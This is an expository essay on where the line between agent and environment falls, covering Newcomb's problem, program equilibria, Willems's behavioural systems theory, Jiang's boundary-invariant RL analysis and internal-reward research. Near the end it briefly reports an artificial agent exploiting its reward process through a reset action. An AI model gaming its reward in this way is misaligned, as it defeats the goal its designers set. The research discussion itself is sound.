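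Jeffrey's theory is more flexible than Savage's, but when utilities are bounded, an agent's preferences no longer determine unique probabilities. Briggs illustrates this with a noise at the door. It is either the mail, which means a bill or a friend's letter, or a visitor, who is a bill collector or the friend. The listener hopes for the mail. Perhaps she thinks the collector (0.3) is more likely than the friend (0.2), and gives the collector's visit a utility of −8 and the friend's 10. Or perhaps she thinks the friend (0.3) is more likely than the collector (0.18), but dreads the collector more, giving his visit a utility of −14 and the friend's 7. With suitable numbers for the bill and the letter, both explanations fit all her preferences, so we can't tell from her preferences alone which visitor she thinks is more likely.

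Jeffrey's formula also treats mere signs of a good outcome as if they caused it. In Newcomb's problem, a billionaire offers someone a closed box and an additional $1,000. She has already put $1,000,000 in the box if she predicted that he would refuse the $1,000, and nothing if she predicted that he would accept it. In Briggs's version, she predicts correctly nine times out of ten. By Jeffrey's formula, refusing is worth $900,000 and accepting $101,000. By Savage's formula, if he gives the million a probability of ½, refusing is worth $500,000 and accepting $501,000.

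Here, as in the student's original table, one act is better in every state, and the probabilities of the states differ from act to act. But studying helps cause a pass, whereas accepting $1,000 cannot empty a box that the billionaire has already filled. Causal decision theorists therefore go back to states that the chooser cannot influence. For the philosopher David Lewis, each state is a full description of how the things a person cares about depend causally on her acts. The student's second table uses a simple version of these states. Lewis's opponents point out that people who refuse the $1,000 end up richer. A similar dispute concerns two isolated prisoners who reason exactly alike.

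According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Some add that it may be rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take only one box, although taking only one box remains irrational. This concedes a good deal to the embedded view, because someone else can inspect the chooser's disposition and act on it before she chooses, whereas in Savage's table she contributes only an act.

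### Players who read each other's programs

Game theory studies decisions by players whose choices affect each other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the standard definition of a game, which gives each player a finite set of strategies and a utility for every combination of strategies. The definition takes these sets as given and lets any strategy of one player be combined with any strategy of the other. We can therefore change one player's choice and hold the other's fixed, as we can with a policy and an environment. Game theorists call such choices simultaneous. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that this means neither player knows the other's action when choosing, even if one chooses first.

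Tennenholtz's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two programmers, who each decide whether to open their private disk space to the public. Suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 4. Refusing is better by 1 whatever the other programmer does, so if they choose independently, both refuse and each gets 1.

Suppose each programmer instead submits a program that can read the other program's text before it outputs a choice. Tennenholtz uses John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. One such program compares the two texts, shares if they are identical and refuses otherwise. If both programmers submit it, both get 3. A programmer who submits any other text against it is refused and gets at most 1. Neither programmer can gain by switching alone, so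 the two programs form an equilibrium. This equilibrium doesn't require trust or repeated play, because changing one program changes what the other does.

Programs can support other outcomes in the same way. Suppose one player always shares and the other shares half the time, so that on average the first gets 1.5 and the second 3.5. Two identical texts, each with a variable that records which player it serves, can support this outcome. Each program plays its part if the texts match and otherwise refuses to share. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any combination of independent strategies, including randomised ones, that gives every player at least as much as she could secure if the others tried to minimise her payoff. In this game, that amount is 1.

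Here, unlike in reinforcement learning, the text of a program matters as well as its choices. If somebody adds a space to one programmer's text, the two files no longer match and both programs refuse, even though the space doesn't change how either program runs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this kind of reason, and studies programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so that programs that act the same are treated the same. But if each program begins by running the other, neither may ever finish. Tennenholtz's programs always halt because his simple language has no loops.

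In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Neither version removes the separation completely, because the programmers still choose their programs independently, even though the programs read each other. Tennenholtz also has to specify a formal grammar for the permitted programs, because without one the programmers would have no definite set of strategies to choose from.

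### A resistor has no input

Control engineers separate a controller from a plant, their word for whatever they want to control. A thermostat controlling a room's temperature receives a signal from a thermometer and sends a signal to a heater. The thermostat's output is the room's input, and vice versa. Once engineers have a model of how the room responds, they can test different thermostats on the model without heating a real room.

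The control theorist Jan Willems objected to this picture in a 2007 article, excerpted in *Jan C. Willems' behavioral systems theory* (2025). He asked, "Did we, system theorists, get the physics right?" He complained that classical theory introduces inputs and outputs from the start, although many physical systems do not come with them.

For example, by Ohm's law, the voltage across a 100-ohm resistor is always 100 times the current through it. If we connect the resistor to a source that holds the voltage at 5 volts, a current of 0.05 amperes flows. If the source instead holds the current at 0.05 amperes, the voltage settles at 5 volts. Voltage looks like the input in the first circuit and current in the second, but the resistor and its law are the same in both.

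Willems therefore describes a system by its behaviour, the set of all the ways its variables can change over time without breaking its laws. We connect two systems by making them share variables. If a 100-ohm and a 200-ohm resistor form a loop with a 9-volt battery, the same current flows through both, and their voltages add up to 9. By Ohm's law, the current must be 0.03 amperes, with 3 volts across the first resistor and 6 across the second. We can calculate this without deciding which resistor acts on which.

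A controller is then one more system that shares variables with the plant and so limits what the plant can do. A spring that pulls a door shut controls the door in this sense, though it has no sensor and sends no signals.

The objection matters when the boundary between agent and environment falls where two physical parts meet. A robot's motor turns its arm, but a heavy load on the arm also slows the motor, so force and speed determine each other. If we drew the boundary between motor and arm, we could not tell from the physics alone which was the action and which was part of the percept. Sutton and Barto place the motors in the environment, which moves the boundary back into the electronics. Engineers design electronic signals to carry influence almost entirely in one direction, as the screen picture and button presses of the Pong program do. Willems's criticism is therefore weak against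 the agent-environment loop in software, but much stronger against the idea that any two physical systems in contact have a nearly one-way channel between them.

### Where the division comes back

Each of these separations lets someone vary a choice while holding the rest of the model fixed. Savage uses this to measure beliefs, game theorists use it to check whether a player could gain by switching strategies, and control engineers use it to compare controllers for the same plant. The alternatives make some of these tasks harder. In the disk-space game, independent choice leads to a single outcome, in which both programmers refuse. With readable programs, many outcomes are equilibria, and the theory alone does not determine which the programmers will reach.

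The alternatives still require a line between what the agent chooses and everything else. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey left the distinctions between acts, states and consequences to whoever applies the theory. His formula can assign a value to both "it rains tomorrow" and "the student studies", so someone using it to choose an action must first decide which propositions are up to her.

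Zerz (2008), in *Behavioral Systems Theory*, explains that Willems's approach treats all variables alike at first and then derives the division into inputs and outputs from the system's law, which generally allows more than one such division. Under Ohm's law, the resistor has exactly one input, which can be either the voltage or the current, because fixing one determines the other.

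## Scaling an Atari screen: the boundary can be moved

Ordinary software can leave the boundary between agent and environment open, much as Ohm's law leaves open which of a resistor's variables is the input. Programs that play Atari games commonly shrink the high-resolution screen image before a neural network reads it. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) points out that we can treat this shrinking as part of either the agent or the environment. If it is part of the agent, the percepts contain the full screen, and the policy consists of the shrinking and the network together. If it is part of the environment, the percepts contain the small picture, and the policy is the network alone.

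The program runs identically in both cases. For each screen and action, the network estimates the total reward to come. This estimate is the same whether we describe it as a function of the full screen or of the small picture. Many learning algorithms use the screen only to compute these estimates, so they make the same updates and the same moves wherever we draw the boundary.

But moving the boundary changes the quantity the network is supposed to estimate. The optimal value function, Q\*, gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose the ball is one pixel higher on one full screen than on another, and the paddle can reach it only in the lower position. Q\* for full screens gives these two states different values, but if shrinking makes them identical, Q\* for small pictures gives them a single value.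 Proving that an algorithm learns "the" optimal value function therefore requires specifying a boundary, even though running the algorithm does not.

### Two contexts and one guess

Jiang's smallest example is a one-step game that begins in context A or B with equal probability. The only available action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner picks the function that best fits past rewards from a set of candidates. Here the set contains only one function, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts.

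If the environment merges the contexts before the agent sees them, the agent faces one context with a random reward, which is 1 with probability 0.5. Q\* is then 0.5, as the candidate predicts. If the agent receives the context and ignores it, Q\* is 1 in A and 0 in B, so the candidate's prediction is wrong in both contexts.

Theorists call a problem realizable if the set of candidates contains Q\*. The same learner with the same data therefore faces a realizable problem under one boundary but not the other. Q\* reflects every distinction in the percepts, but the candidates reflect only those the learner uses, so moving the boundary outwards can add detail to Q\* without adding any candidates.

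The usual analysis allows for such mismatches by subtracting a penalty. In one-step problems, the learner's expected reward $v$ satisfies

$$v \ge v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here $v^*$ is the expected reward of the optimal policy, which is 0.5 under both boundaries. $C$ measures how thoroughly the data cover the available actions, and is 1 when there is only one action. $\epsilon$ is how much the squared error of the learner's choice exceeds that of the best candidate, which is 0 when there is only one candidate. $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the mean squared difference between the best candidate and Q\*.

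Merging the contexts makes this difference 0 and the guaranteed reward 0.5. Distinguishing them raises the difference to ½ × (1 − 0.5)² + ½ × (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and lowers the guaranteed reward to 0.5 − 2 × √0.25 = −0.5.

A guarantee of −0.5 is useless, because no reward in the game is below 0. The learner earns 0.5 on average in both cases, since with only one action it cannot choose badly. Jiang acknowledges this and uses the example only to show the inconsistency. We could pick the boundary with the best guarantee, but a realistic problem may have many possible boundaries, including some that nobody has thought of.

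The learner may not be able to tell from data whether a problem is realizable, either. Suppose a game has so many contexts that the learner never sees the same one twice, and half the rewards are 1 and half are 0. If every reward is a coin flip, a constant prediction of 0.5 is correct. If each context has its own fixed reward, the same prediction has a mean squared error of 0.25 relative to Q\*. The data look alike in both cases, and Jiang uses this to prove that no algorithm can reliably check realizability from a finite sample of ordinary experience.

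A learner that could return to the same context would soon find out, but what counts as "the same context" again depends on the boundary. Restoring a copy of the console's entire memory also restores its random-number generator, so the apparently random events repeat, but they may not if we only reproduce the same observations and actions.

### Averages instead of states

Jiang's alternative is an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees stay the same wherever the boundary lies. It uses states and actions only through the numbers that the candidates assign to them, averaged over data that could arise naturally. In the small example, the candidate's average prediction must equal the average reward. Both are 0.5, so the candidate and the guarantee of 0.5 are valid under both boundaries. More generally, if a one-step problem is realizable under at least one boundary, Jiang's conditions hold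 under all of them, so the analysis works without knowing which boundary that is.

Correct averages are not enough. Suppose the reward is always 0.5 in both contexts. A candidate that predicts 1 in A and 0 in B is right on average but has a mean squared error of 0.25. Another that predicts 0.6 in both is wrong on average but has an error of only 0.01, so the learner picks it. Jiang therefore also requires that any candidate's extra squared error equal its mean squared distance from the valid one, which ensures that reducing the error leads towards a valid function.

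Games with many steps need a longer procedure. Jiang analyses fitted Q-iteration, the prototype of a popular method for learning Atari games. It works from a batch of records, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary candidate $f$ and computes a target for each record:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s', a')$$

For example, if the reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the highest prediction for the next state is 0.5, the target is 0.45. The algorithm then selects the candidate that fits the targets best, computes new targets from it, and repeats.

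The usual proof assumes Bellman completeness, which means that for any candidate, the function giving its expected target for every state and action is also a candidate. Completeness is stronger than realizability and also depends on the boundary, because the expected target in a state depends on what counts as a state. Jiang instead requires some candidate to match the targets on average under every distribution of states and actions that policies built from the candidates can produce. The condition on squared errors still applies. Jiang proves that the update then leaves some candidate essentially unchanged, and uses that candidate in place of Q\*. As the fitting errors shrink and the iterations continue, the learner does at least as well as the policy that follows this candidate's predictions.

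This approach gives up the idea that each state has a correct value. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it, holds only on average. The learner also competes with a policy built from its own candidates, which is a more modest standard than the best policy imaginable. One could in principle use data to test the new conditions, but testing them for every candidate and every distribution would take a great deal of computation.

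Jiang does not want theorists to insist on such analyses everywhere, because boundary-dependent assumptions are stronger and make the mathematics easier. Later work still uses them. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) shows that learning can succeed without completeness. In one example, violating completeness slows learning by a factor of about three, where older analyses predicted a permanent error. But the paper still compares candidates with their exact updates, which Jiang lists as boundary-dependent.

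### A demonstrator who sees the coin

That list also includes the optimal policy and the reward it earns. The expected reward of a fixed policy from the start of the game is not on it, because we can run the policy many times and average the results without deciding where the agent ends and the environment begins.

A coin game modelled on one of Jiang's constructions shows the difference. A player picks either a fair coin or one that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone flips it, and the player calls heads or tails, earning 1 for a correct call. If the percept leaves out the result of the flip, the best policy is to pick the biased coin and call heads, which earns 0.9 on average. If the percept includes the result, the best policy always calls correctly and earns 1 with either coin. But the fixed policy "pick the biased coin and call heads" earns 0.9 on average in both cases.

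A player who cannot see the coin also learns nothing useful from watching an optimal player who can. The player who sees it has no reason to prefer the biased coin, so the demonstrations may show either coin being chosen. Jiang warns of a similar problem in Atari research. To produce demonstrations for a network, researchers often use a planner that copies the console's memory and tries out different moves. The planner can then predict events that are random given the network's inputs.

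We can make any environment deterministic by including all future random events in its initial state, an extreme choice that Jiang calls "boundary 0". Algorithms designed for deterministic environments avoid many of the difficulties of reinforcement learning, but at this boundary such an algorithm would try to learn the values of an agent that knows every coin flip in advance. The actual learner has no candidates that use this knowledge.

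### Thermostats and reference frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point from value functions to agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They adapt four conditions from earlier philosophical work, which require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that applying each condition requires a further choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

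On the boundary, they cite Jiang and Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What Is an Agent?*. They also use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include in the model. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is a poor candidate for the source of its own fall, because the energy came from the ball and its operator.

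Goals are harder to identify. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if 20 degrees were its goal. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, so we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count as adaptation. A Pong program that moves its paddle up when the ball is high and down when it is low changes its output with its input, but it always follows the same rule.

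Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical. They don't rigorously define a reference frame or formally prove their claim, though they think the field already has what it needs to do both. They also leave open how to choose a frame. Their case is strongest for the boundary, where Jiang's mathematics supports it. For the other conditions, they show that several frames are available, but not that all frames are equally good. In physics, an object's speed also depends on the frame, but physicists can convert speeds from one frame to another and know which quantities stay the same. The expected reward of a fixed policy is one such quantity for Jiang's boundaries. Nobody has yet developed a comparable theory for agency as a whole.

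### Better and worse places for the line

Some choices of frame lead to wrong predictions. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, study a learner with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their rewards. The actor tries to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither part alone is trying to maximise the true reward, but the pair, counted as one agent, does maximise it. Jørgensen and colleagues accept the single agent if it faithfully summarises the more detailed model, including how the parts would respond to changes. If the critic could only give every action the same prediction, the actor would have no reason to prefer the rewarding one, and modelling the pair as a single reward-maximiser would give wrong predictions. They also exclude agents whose goals every outcome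 satisfies equally well, since such goals can't be used to predict anything. The test still starts from a given list of variables, so it narrows the choice of frame but doesn't settle it.

The boundary also affects how hard a problem looks. Suppose two robots each choose the left or right door, and both get a reward of 1 if they choose the same one. One robot picks left with probability 0.9 at first, and with probability 0.3 after some learning. The rules of the game stay the same, but if we count this robot as part of the other's environment, the value of going left drops from 0.9 to 0.3. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) proves that drawing the boundary this way preserves the expected reward of every policy as long as the other players' policies stay fixed within an episode. Malenfant describes the boundary as moving when the other players learn. It seems clearer to say that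 the environment changes, since the same robot remains on the agent's side throughout.

In the workshop paper *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding. A Pong player who has mastered the controls might come to treat the paddle's position as something she chooses rather than something she observes. This departs from Sutton and Barto's rule that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge.

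Their rule would place a fixed shrinking step in the environment, because the network cannot change it. But *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows different boundaries for different purposes, and the purpose often determines where the boundary goes. For example, in current systems built on language models, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes the model, the environment, and a "harness" that manages the model's context and actions. A harness that shortens old messages before the model reads them does much the same job as the code that shrinks the Atari screen. Someone comparing two models in the same harness can sensibly count the harness as part of the environment, but someone comparing two complete products should count it as part of the agent.

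### Still outside the world

In the later *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) object that standard theory keeps agent and environment strictly separate, whether the useful information lies in the world or in the agent's internal representation. They are interested in behaviour that improves the relation between the two, such as rearranging a workspace before starting work, and in the related idea that thinking extends beyond the head. They propose coherence, a drive towards a good coupling between agent and environment, as a principle separate from reward. The ordinary formalism can represent tidying a desk as an action that increases later reward, and they accept that such behaviour may well maximise reward. Their stronger point is that a standard learner has difficulty finding it, because the reward comes long after the tidying. They leave most of the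 mathematics of coherence to later work.

None of Jiang's boundaries turns Alexei into Emmy. Each still cleanly separates the agent from its environment, whether it is drawn between the screen and the step that shrinks the image, between two layers of the network, or at the console's memory. Demski and Garrabrant object to that separation.

Moving the boundary also doesn't let the model represent somebody unplugging the computer that runs the network. If we count the computer as part of the environment, the model still contains an agent that supplies the next action, and if we count it as part of the agent, the model can't represent the unplugging at all. To represent it, we would have to start with a world whose laws also govern the computer, as researchers do when they try to derive a boundary from a world's dynamics.

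## An animal's reward: part of the environment lies inside the organism

A console sends the Pong program its score, but a thirsty animal receives no such number from outside when it drinks. Neurons in its brain produce the signal that makes drinking rewarding. In reinforcement learning, however, the environment supplies the reward. Sutton and Barto's rule of control resolves this apparent conflict by treating most of the body, including whatever computes the reward, as part of the environment.

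In reinforcement learning, the critic is whatever evaluates an agent's behaviour and issues the reward. An animal's critic is in its head, so *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) divides the environment in two. The external environment is the world around the body. The internal environment consists of the parts of the body that are not the agent, including the critic. The agent and the internal environment together make up the organism, so the agent is smaller than the animal.

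In this picture, the agent sends a decision to the internal environment, whose muscles turn it into a movement. The external environment responds with sensations, and the internal environment converts these into a state and a reward for the agent. A pat on the head, for example, comes from the external environment but becomes a reward only after this conversion.

This critic differs from the one in an actor-critic learner, which is part of the agent and predicts rewards. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) warn against confusing the two in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*. They also distinguish rewards from reward signals. Food is a reward in the psychologist's sense, while the reward in reinforcement learning theory is a number that corresponds to the signal food triggers in the brain.

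The split does not change the mathematics, because if $x$ is the state of the external environment and $y$ is the state of the internal one, the pair $(x, y)$ is the state of a single ordinary environment. If drinking is rewarding only when the animal is thirsty, an agent that perceives the water but not the thirst gets a reward that looks random, as in Jiang's example with two merged contexts.

A programmer writes one reward for winning at backgammon and another for the next game, but an animal has to handle all its problems with one motivational system. Chentanez and colleagues therefore looked for a critic that would be useful in many tasks, which is why they wanted the split.

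### The playroom

They tested one such agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks that turn music on and off. The agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker around the room. When its eye and hand are both on an object, it can use the object, for example by flicking the switch or kicking the ball towards the marker. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on. The agent can see the blocks' colours only when the light is on, so to make the monkey cry out, it has to turn on the light, start the music, turn off the light and then kick the ball into the bell. This takes 14 actions, including the eye and hand movements.

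The critic treats any change in light or sound as a salient event. When such an event first occurs, the learner begins to build a skill for producing it. A skill is a small policy with its own rules about where it can start and when it ends. The learner also builds a model that predicts how likely the skill is to produce the event $e$ from a given state $s$. The reward for the event is

$$r = \tau\,[1 - P(e \mid s)]$$

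where $\tau$ is a constant. If $\tau$ is 1 and the model gives the event a probability of 0.1, its reward is 0.9. After practice has raised the probability to 0.95, the same event earns only 0.05. The agent therefore repeats a surprising event until it can predict it, and then gets "bored" and moves on.

The agent learned to work the light first and tried it many times before moving on to harder events. It kept using the switch after the light had almost stopped being rewarding, because it needed the switch to reach the music and the monkey. It learned the more complex skills relatively quickly once it had the simpler ones.

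Chentanez and colleagues then added an external reward for making the monkey cry out. They compared an agent that received only this reward with one that also received rewards for surprise. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the second agent took clearly fewer steps between cries.

The comparison does not show how much of this came from surprise and how much from having reusable skills. The researchers also chose which events counted as salient, and the ones they chose, changes in light and sound, are also the steps that lead to the monkey. They intended this choice to suit many environments but tested it in only one, which they call a toy domain. They add that surprise cannot explain everything that makes exploration interesting.

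In the experiment, the critic calculates surprise from the learner's own predictions, but the diagram allows only decisions to pass from the agent to the internal environment. The history-based formalism can accommodate this because the predictions follow from past states and actions, and an environment may use the whole history to determine a reward.

A Markov decision process whose state is only the current scene can't do the same, because turning on the same light in the same room earns 0.9 early on and 0.05 later. *VendiRL* (2025), a paper on learning diverse skills, notes that such changing rewards typically create a POMDP, since the agent does not observe what makes them change. The playroom agent still estimates values from the current state alone, so the values it is trying to estimate change as it learns.

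### Evolution as the designer

The playroom's critic came from its programmers, while an animal's came from evolution. Singh and colleagues therefore separate reward from fitness, a score for a whole lifetime that stands in for reproductive success. Let $F(h)$ be the fitness of a lifetime with history $h$. For a given learner $A$ and a range of environments $E$, the optimal reward function is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

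We evaluate a candidate reward function $r$ by giving it to the learner, running the learner in many sampled environments, and averaging its fitness over those lifetimes. Evolution searches across lifetimes for a good reward function, while the learner, guided only by the reward, searches for good behaviour within one lifetime.

In the first experiment, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it during the one step when the box is half-open. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step. In the harsher version, a life lasts 20,000 steps and there is no food during the first 10,000.

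Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions that depended on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. They compared the best with the best "fitness-based" function, which distinguishes only between satiated and hungry states. These are the two functions for the harsher version:

| Situation | Best fitness-based reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
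| Satiated, one box open | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.01 | −0.05 |

Under the reward function in the last column, opening a box makes hunger briefly less unpleasant, even if the box is empty. The agent therefore plays with the boxes during the foodless half of its life and already knows the way to them when the food arrives. It also learns to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, while the agent with the fitness-based reward tends to wait beside one box until it closes. Some reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

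The search included the fitness-based reward, so the best reward it found had to do at least as well in expected fitness. The informative result is that the best reward function rewarded play. However, Singh and colleagues chose the features that a reward could depend on, and they set the closing probability so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile. The search also took a lot of computation, since testing 54,000 reward functions in 200 sampled environments each requires 10.8 million simulated lifetimes, even before varying the learner's other settings.

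They use the experiment to argue that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. All of an animal's reward signals, including those for food, come from its internal environment, so their source does not distinguish the two. The difference is how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness. Eating does so almost immediately, whereas opening an empty box may help thousands of steps later. This fits observations that monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window and that hungry rats sometimes explore instead of eating.

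### A designer's goal and an agent's goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that if a robot has limited abilities, an engineer who wants it to collect worms may be making a mistake by rewarding it for worms.

Sorg and colleagues' test environment has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. From the farthest positions, the agent must plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. A planner that looks only three steps ahead often foresees no reward, so it moves at random. The researchers add a weighted term, $1 - 1/c$, to the reward, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. If that was ten steps ago, the term adds 0.9 times its weight. The term encourages the agent to search systematically by favoring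 actions it hasn't taken recently in that state.

The added reward makes no difference to an agent that does not plan, because such an agent acts randomly under any reward. It also doesn't help an agent that plans eight steps ahead, which already behaves in the best way when only worms are rewarded. It helps agents between these extremes a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further would.

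In a second version, the agent can plan as far ahead as it likes but sees the worm only when it reaches it. It also treats its current observation as the complete state, so its model predicts worms where it has found them before. Over 10,000 steps, these were the average numbers of worms eaten:

| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.09 |
| Moving at random | 60 |
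| With the best reward found | 745 |
| Keeping track of where the worm could be | 1,153 |

The agent rewarded only for worms got stuck and did worse than chance. The agent caught far more worms when variety earned more reward than worms did. The best reward function gave 0.147 for a worm and about 0.89 for an action the agent had not taken in that state for ten steps. Singh and colleagues, who use the same environment, count the record of recent actions as part of the internal environment. This record holds information about the past that the agent's own state lacks.

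The best reward also depends on the agent's other limits. In one environment, the agent's sensor cannot distinguish two squares in a dark room, and an agent rewarded only for worms keeps entering and leaving on the same side. Adding a penalty for entering places that its model predicts badly makes it take the longer route around the room. Its average rises from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0903 for the best agent that avoids the room. The same reward also worked well in an environment where a fan blows the agent back, which is modest evidence that it was not tailored to a single environment.

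Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from such rewards. If they are right, the best internal environment depends on the agent inside it. Under the formalism, we can still replace the three-step planner with an eight-step one and leave the environment unchanged, but the reward that suited the first planner may be useless to the second.

Their result also qualifies Sutton and Barto's advice that a reward should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A reward for variety guides how the agent looks for worms. Singh and colleagues still think the advice is sound for people who write rewards by hand, because agents often learn to collect a reward for a subgoal without reaching the goal. They found their own rewards through an extensive search instead.

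### Thirst and batteries

Later researchers mostly developed the search and the internal environment separately. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces the search from a 2009 version of the optimal reward problem, through methods that improve a reward by small adjustments, to language models that write and revise reward functions as code. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) uses evolutionary search to look for programs that score how interesting a new mathematical object is, in ways that lead to long-term success on an external measure. These methods do not require an explicit internal environment. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one common approach is to add intrinsic and extrinsic rewards in a weighted sum.

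The internal environment has a larger role in research on bodily regulation. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) presents a theory that Keramati and Gutkin proposed in 2011. A body has a set point for each vital quantity, such as water, and its drive measures how far it is from these set points. Reward is the reduction in drive. If an animal is 10 units short of water, a drink of 5 units reduces its drive from 10 to 5 and gives a reward of 5. If the animal is already at the set point, the same drink takes it 5 units past and gives a reward of −5.

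This definition makes maximising reward equivalent to keeping the body near its set points. For any path that ends at the set point, the discounted rewards add up to

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,(d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t d_{t+1}$$

The initial drive $d_0$ is the same for every path, so the path with the most reward has the smallest sum of discounted deviations. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, an animal that makes up its 10-unit deficit in one drink receives a reward of 10, and one that takes two drinks of 5 receives 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. Without discounting, both would receive 10, and the animal would have no reason to drink sooner.

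Yoshida and colleagues give the internal and external states separate dynamics, linked by resources such as water. This structure can produce anticipation, as in one simulation where an animal that hears a bell before each cold spell learns to shiver in advance. They caution that "internal" and "external" are loose terms, because the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define.

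A robot's internal variables may be electrical. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an explicit internal environment that monitors battery level and mission time and produces a motivational signal that strengthens as the deficit grows. In *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), Candia-Rivera classifies a variable as internal by its function in regulation, not by where its signal originates. The review also describes a proposal in which "boundary states" would be the only path between internal and external states, so the environment would contain an interface of its own.

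Candia-Rivera subtracts a penalty for unhealthy internal states from the task reward, and suggests that success at the task may then not make up for severe internal damage. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee this. If the penalty for overheating is 5 and the reward for the task is 6, a robot that overheats to complete the task still gains a net reward of 1. The penalty has to rise steeply enough to outweigh any reward the task can give.

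An agent's internal environment can also affect other agents. In one condition of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent's observations include its partner's internal state. If the agents were robots, one robot's low battery would be part of the other's percept.

### Within reach of the critic

Moving the critic into the body leaves the theory's equations unchanged and explains how an environment can supply an animal's reward. It also assumes that the agent can influence the reward only through actions that the critic judges by its usual rule. This assumption is reasonable for a backgammon program whose moves cannot affect the code that keeps score, but it is less safe for an animal, because the animal's actions can affect the brain tissue that serves as its critic.

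Singh and colleagues mention that animals without any bodily deficit will work eagerly for electrical stimulation of the brain. They cite this as evidence against the theory that all motivation comes from bodily needs, but it is also a case in which an action triggers the reward signal directly. Drug use is another such case. *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* explains that tasty food and addictive drugs both strongly affect dopamine neurons, which are central to how the brain processes reward. Yoshida and colleagues describe a model of cocaine addiction in which the set point can shift and the simulated user takes more and more of the drug.

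In the standard model, pressing a lever that stimulates the brain is an action followed by a high reward. The model cannot classify this as a mistake, because total reward is its only standard of success. The framework of Singh and colleagues can classify it as one because it measures fitness separately, and an animal that presses the lever until it starves has a high reward but low fitness. Their search would also eliminate critics that are easy to trigger in this way, but only if the environments it sampled contained such levers. Brains evolved in environments without electrodes, so evolution could not select against this weakness.

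Artificial agents can also tamper with their rewards. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports an example from an earlier study, in which a reward for satiation failed because a reset action let the agent exploit the reward process itself.

The split also assumes that the internal environment affects the agent only through states and rewards. In a real animal, low blood sugar is a signal the brain can respond to, but it can also impair the brain's ability to choose. The model represents only the signal. However much of the body we assign to the internal environment, the remaining agent is still an Alexei, because hunger can't damage its policy.

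## A cart with one bit of memory: storing the past outside the agent

The worm-hunting agent had an external record of its recent actions but could not choose what to write in it. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling studied agents that can make this choice. In their load-unload problem, a cart moves along a row of five locations. It starts at the unloading point at the left end, picks up a load at the right end, and earns a reward when it brings the load back.

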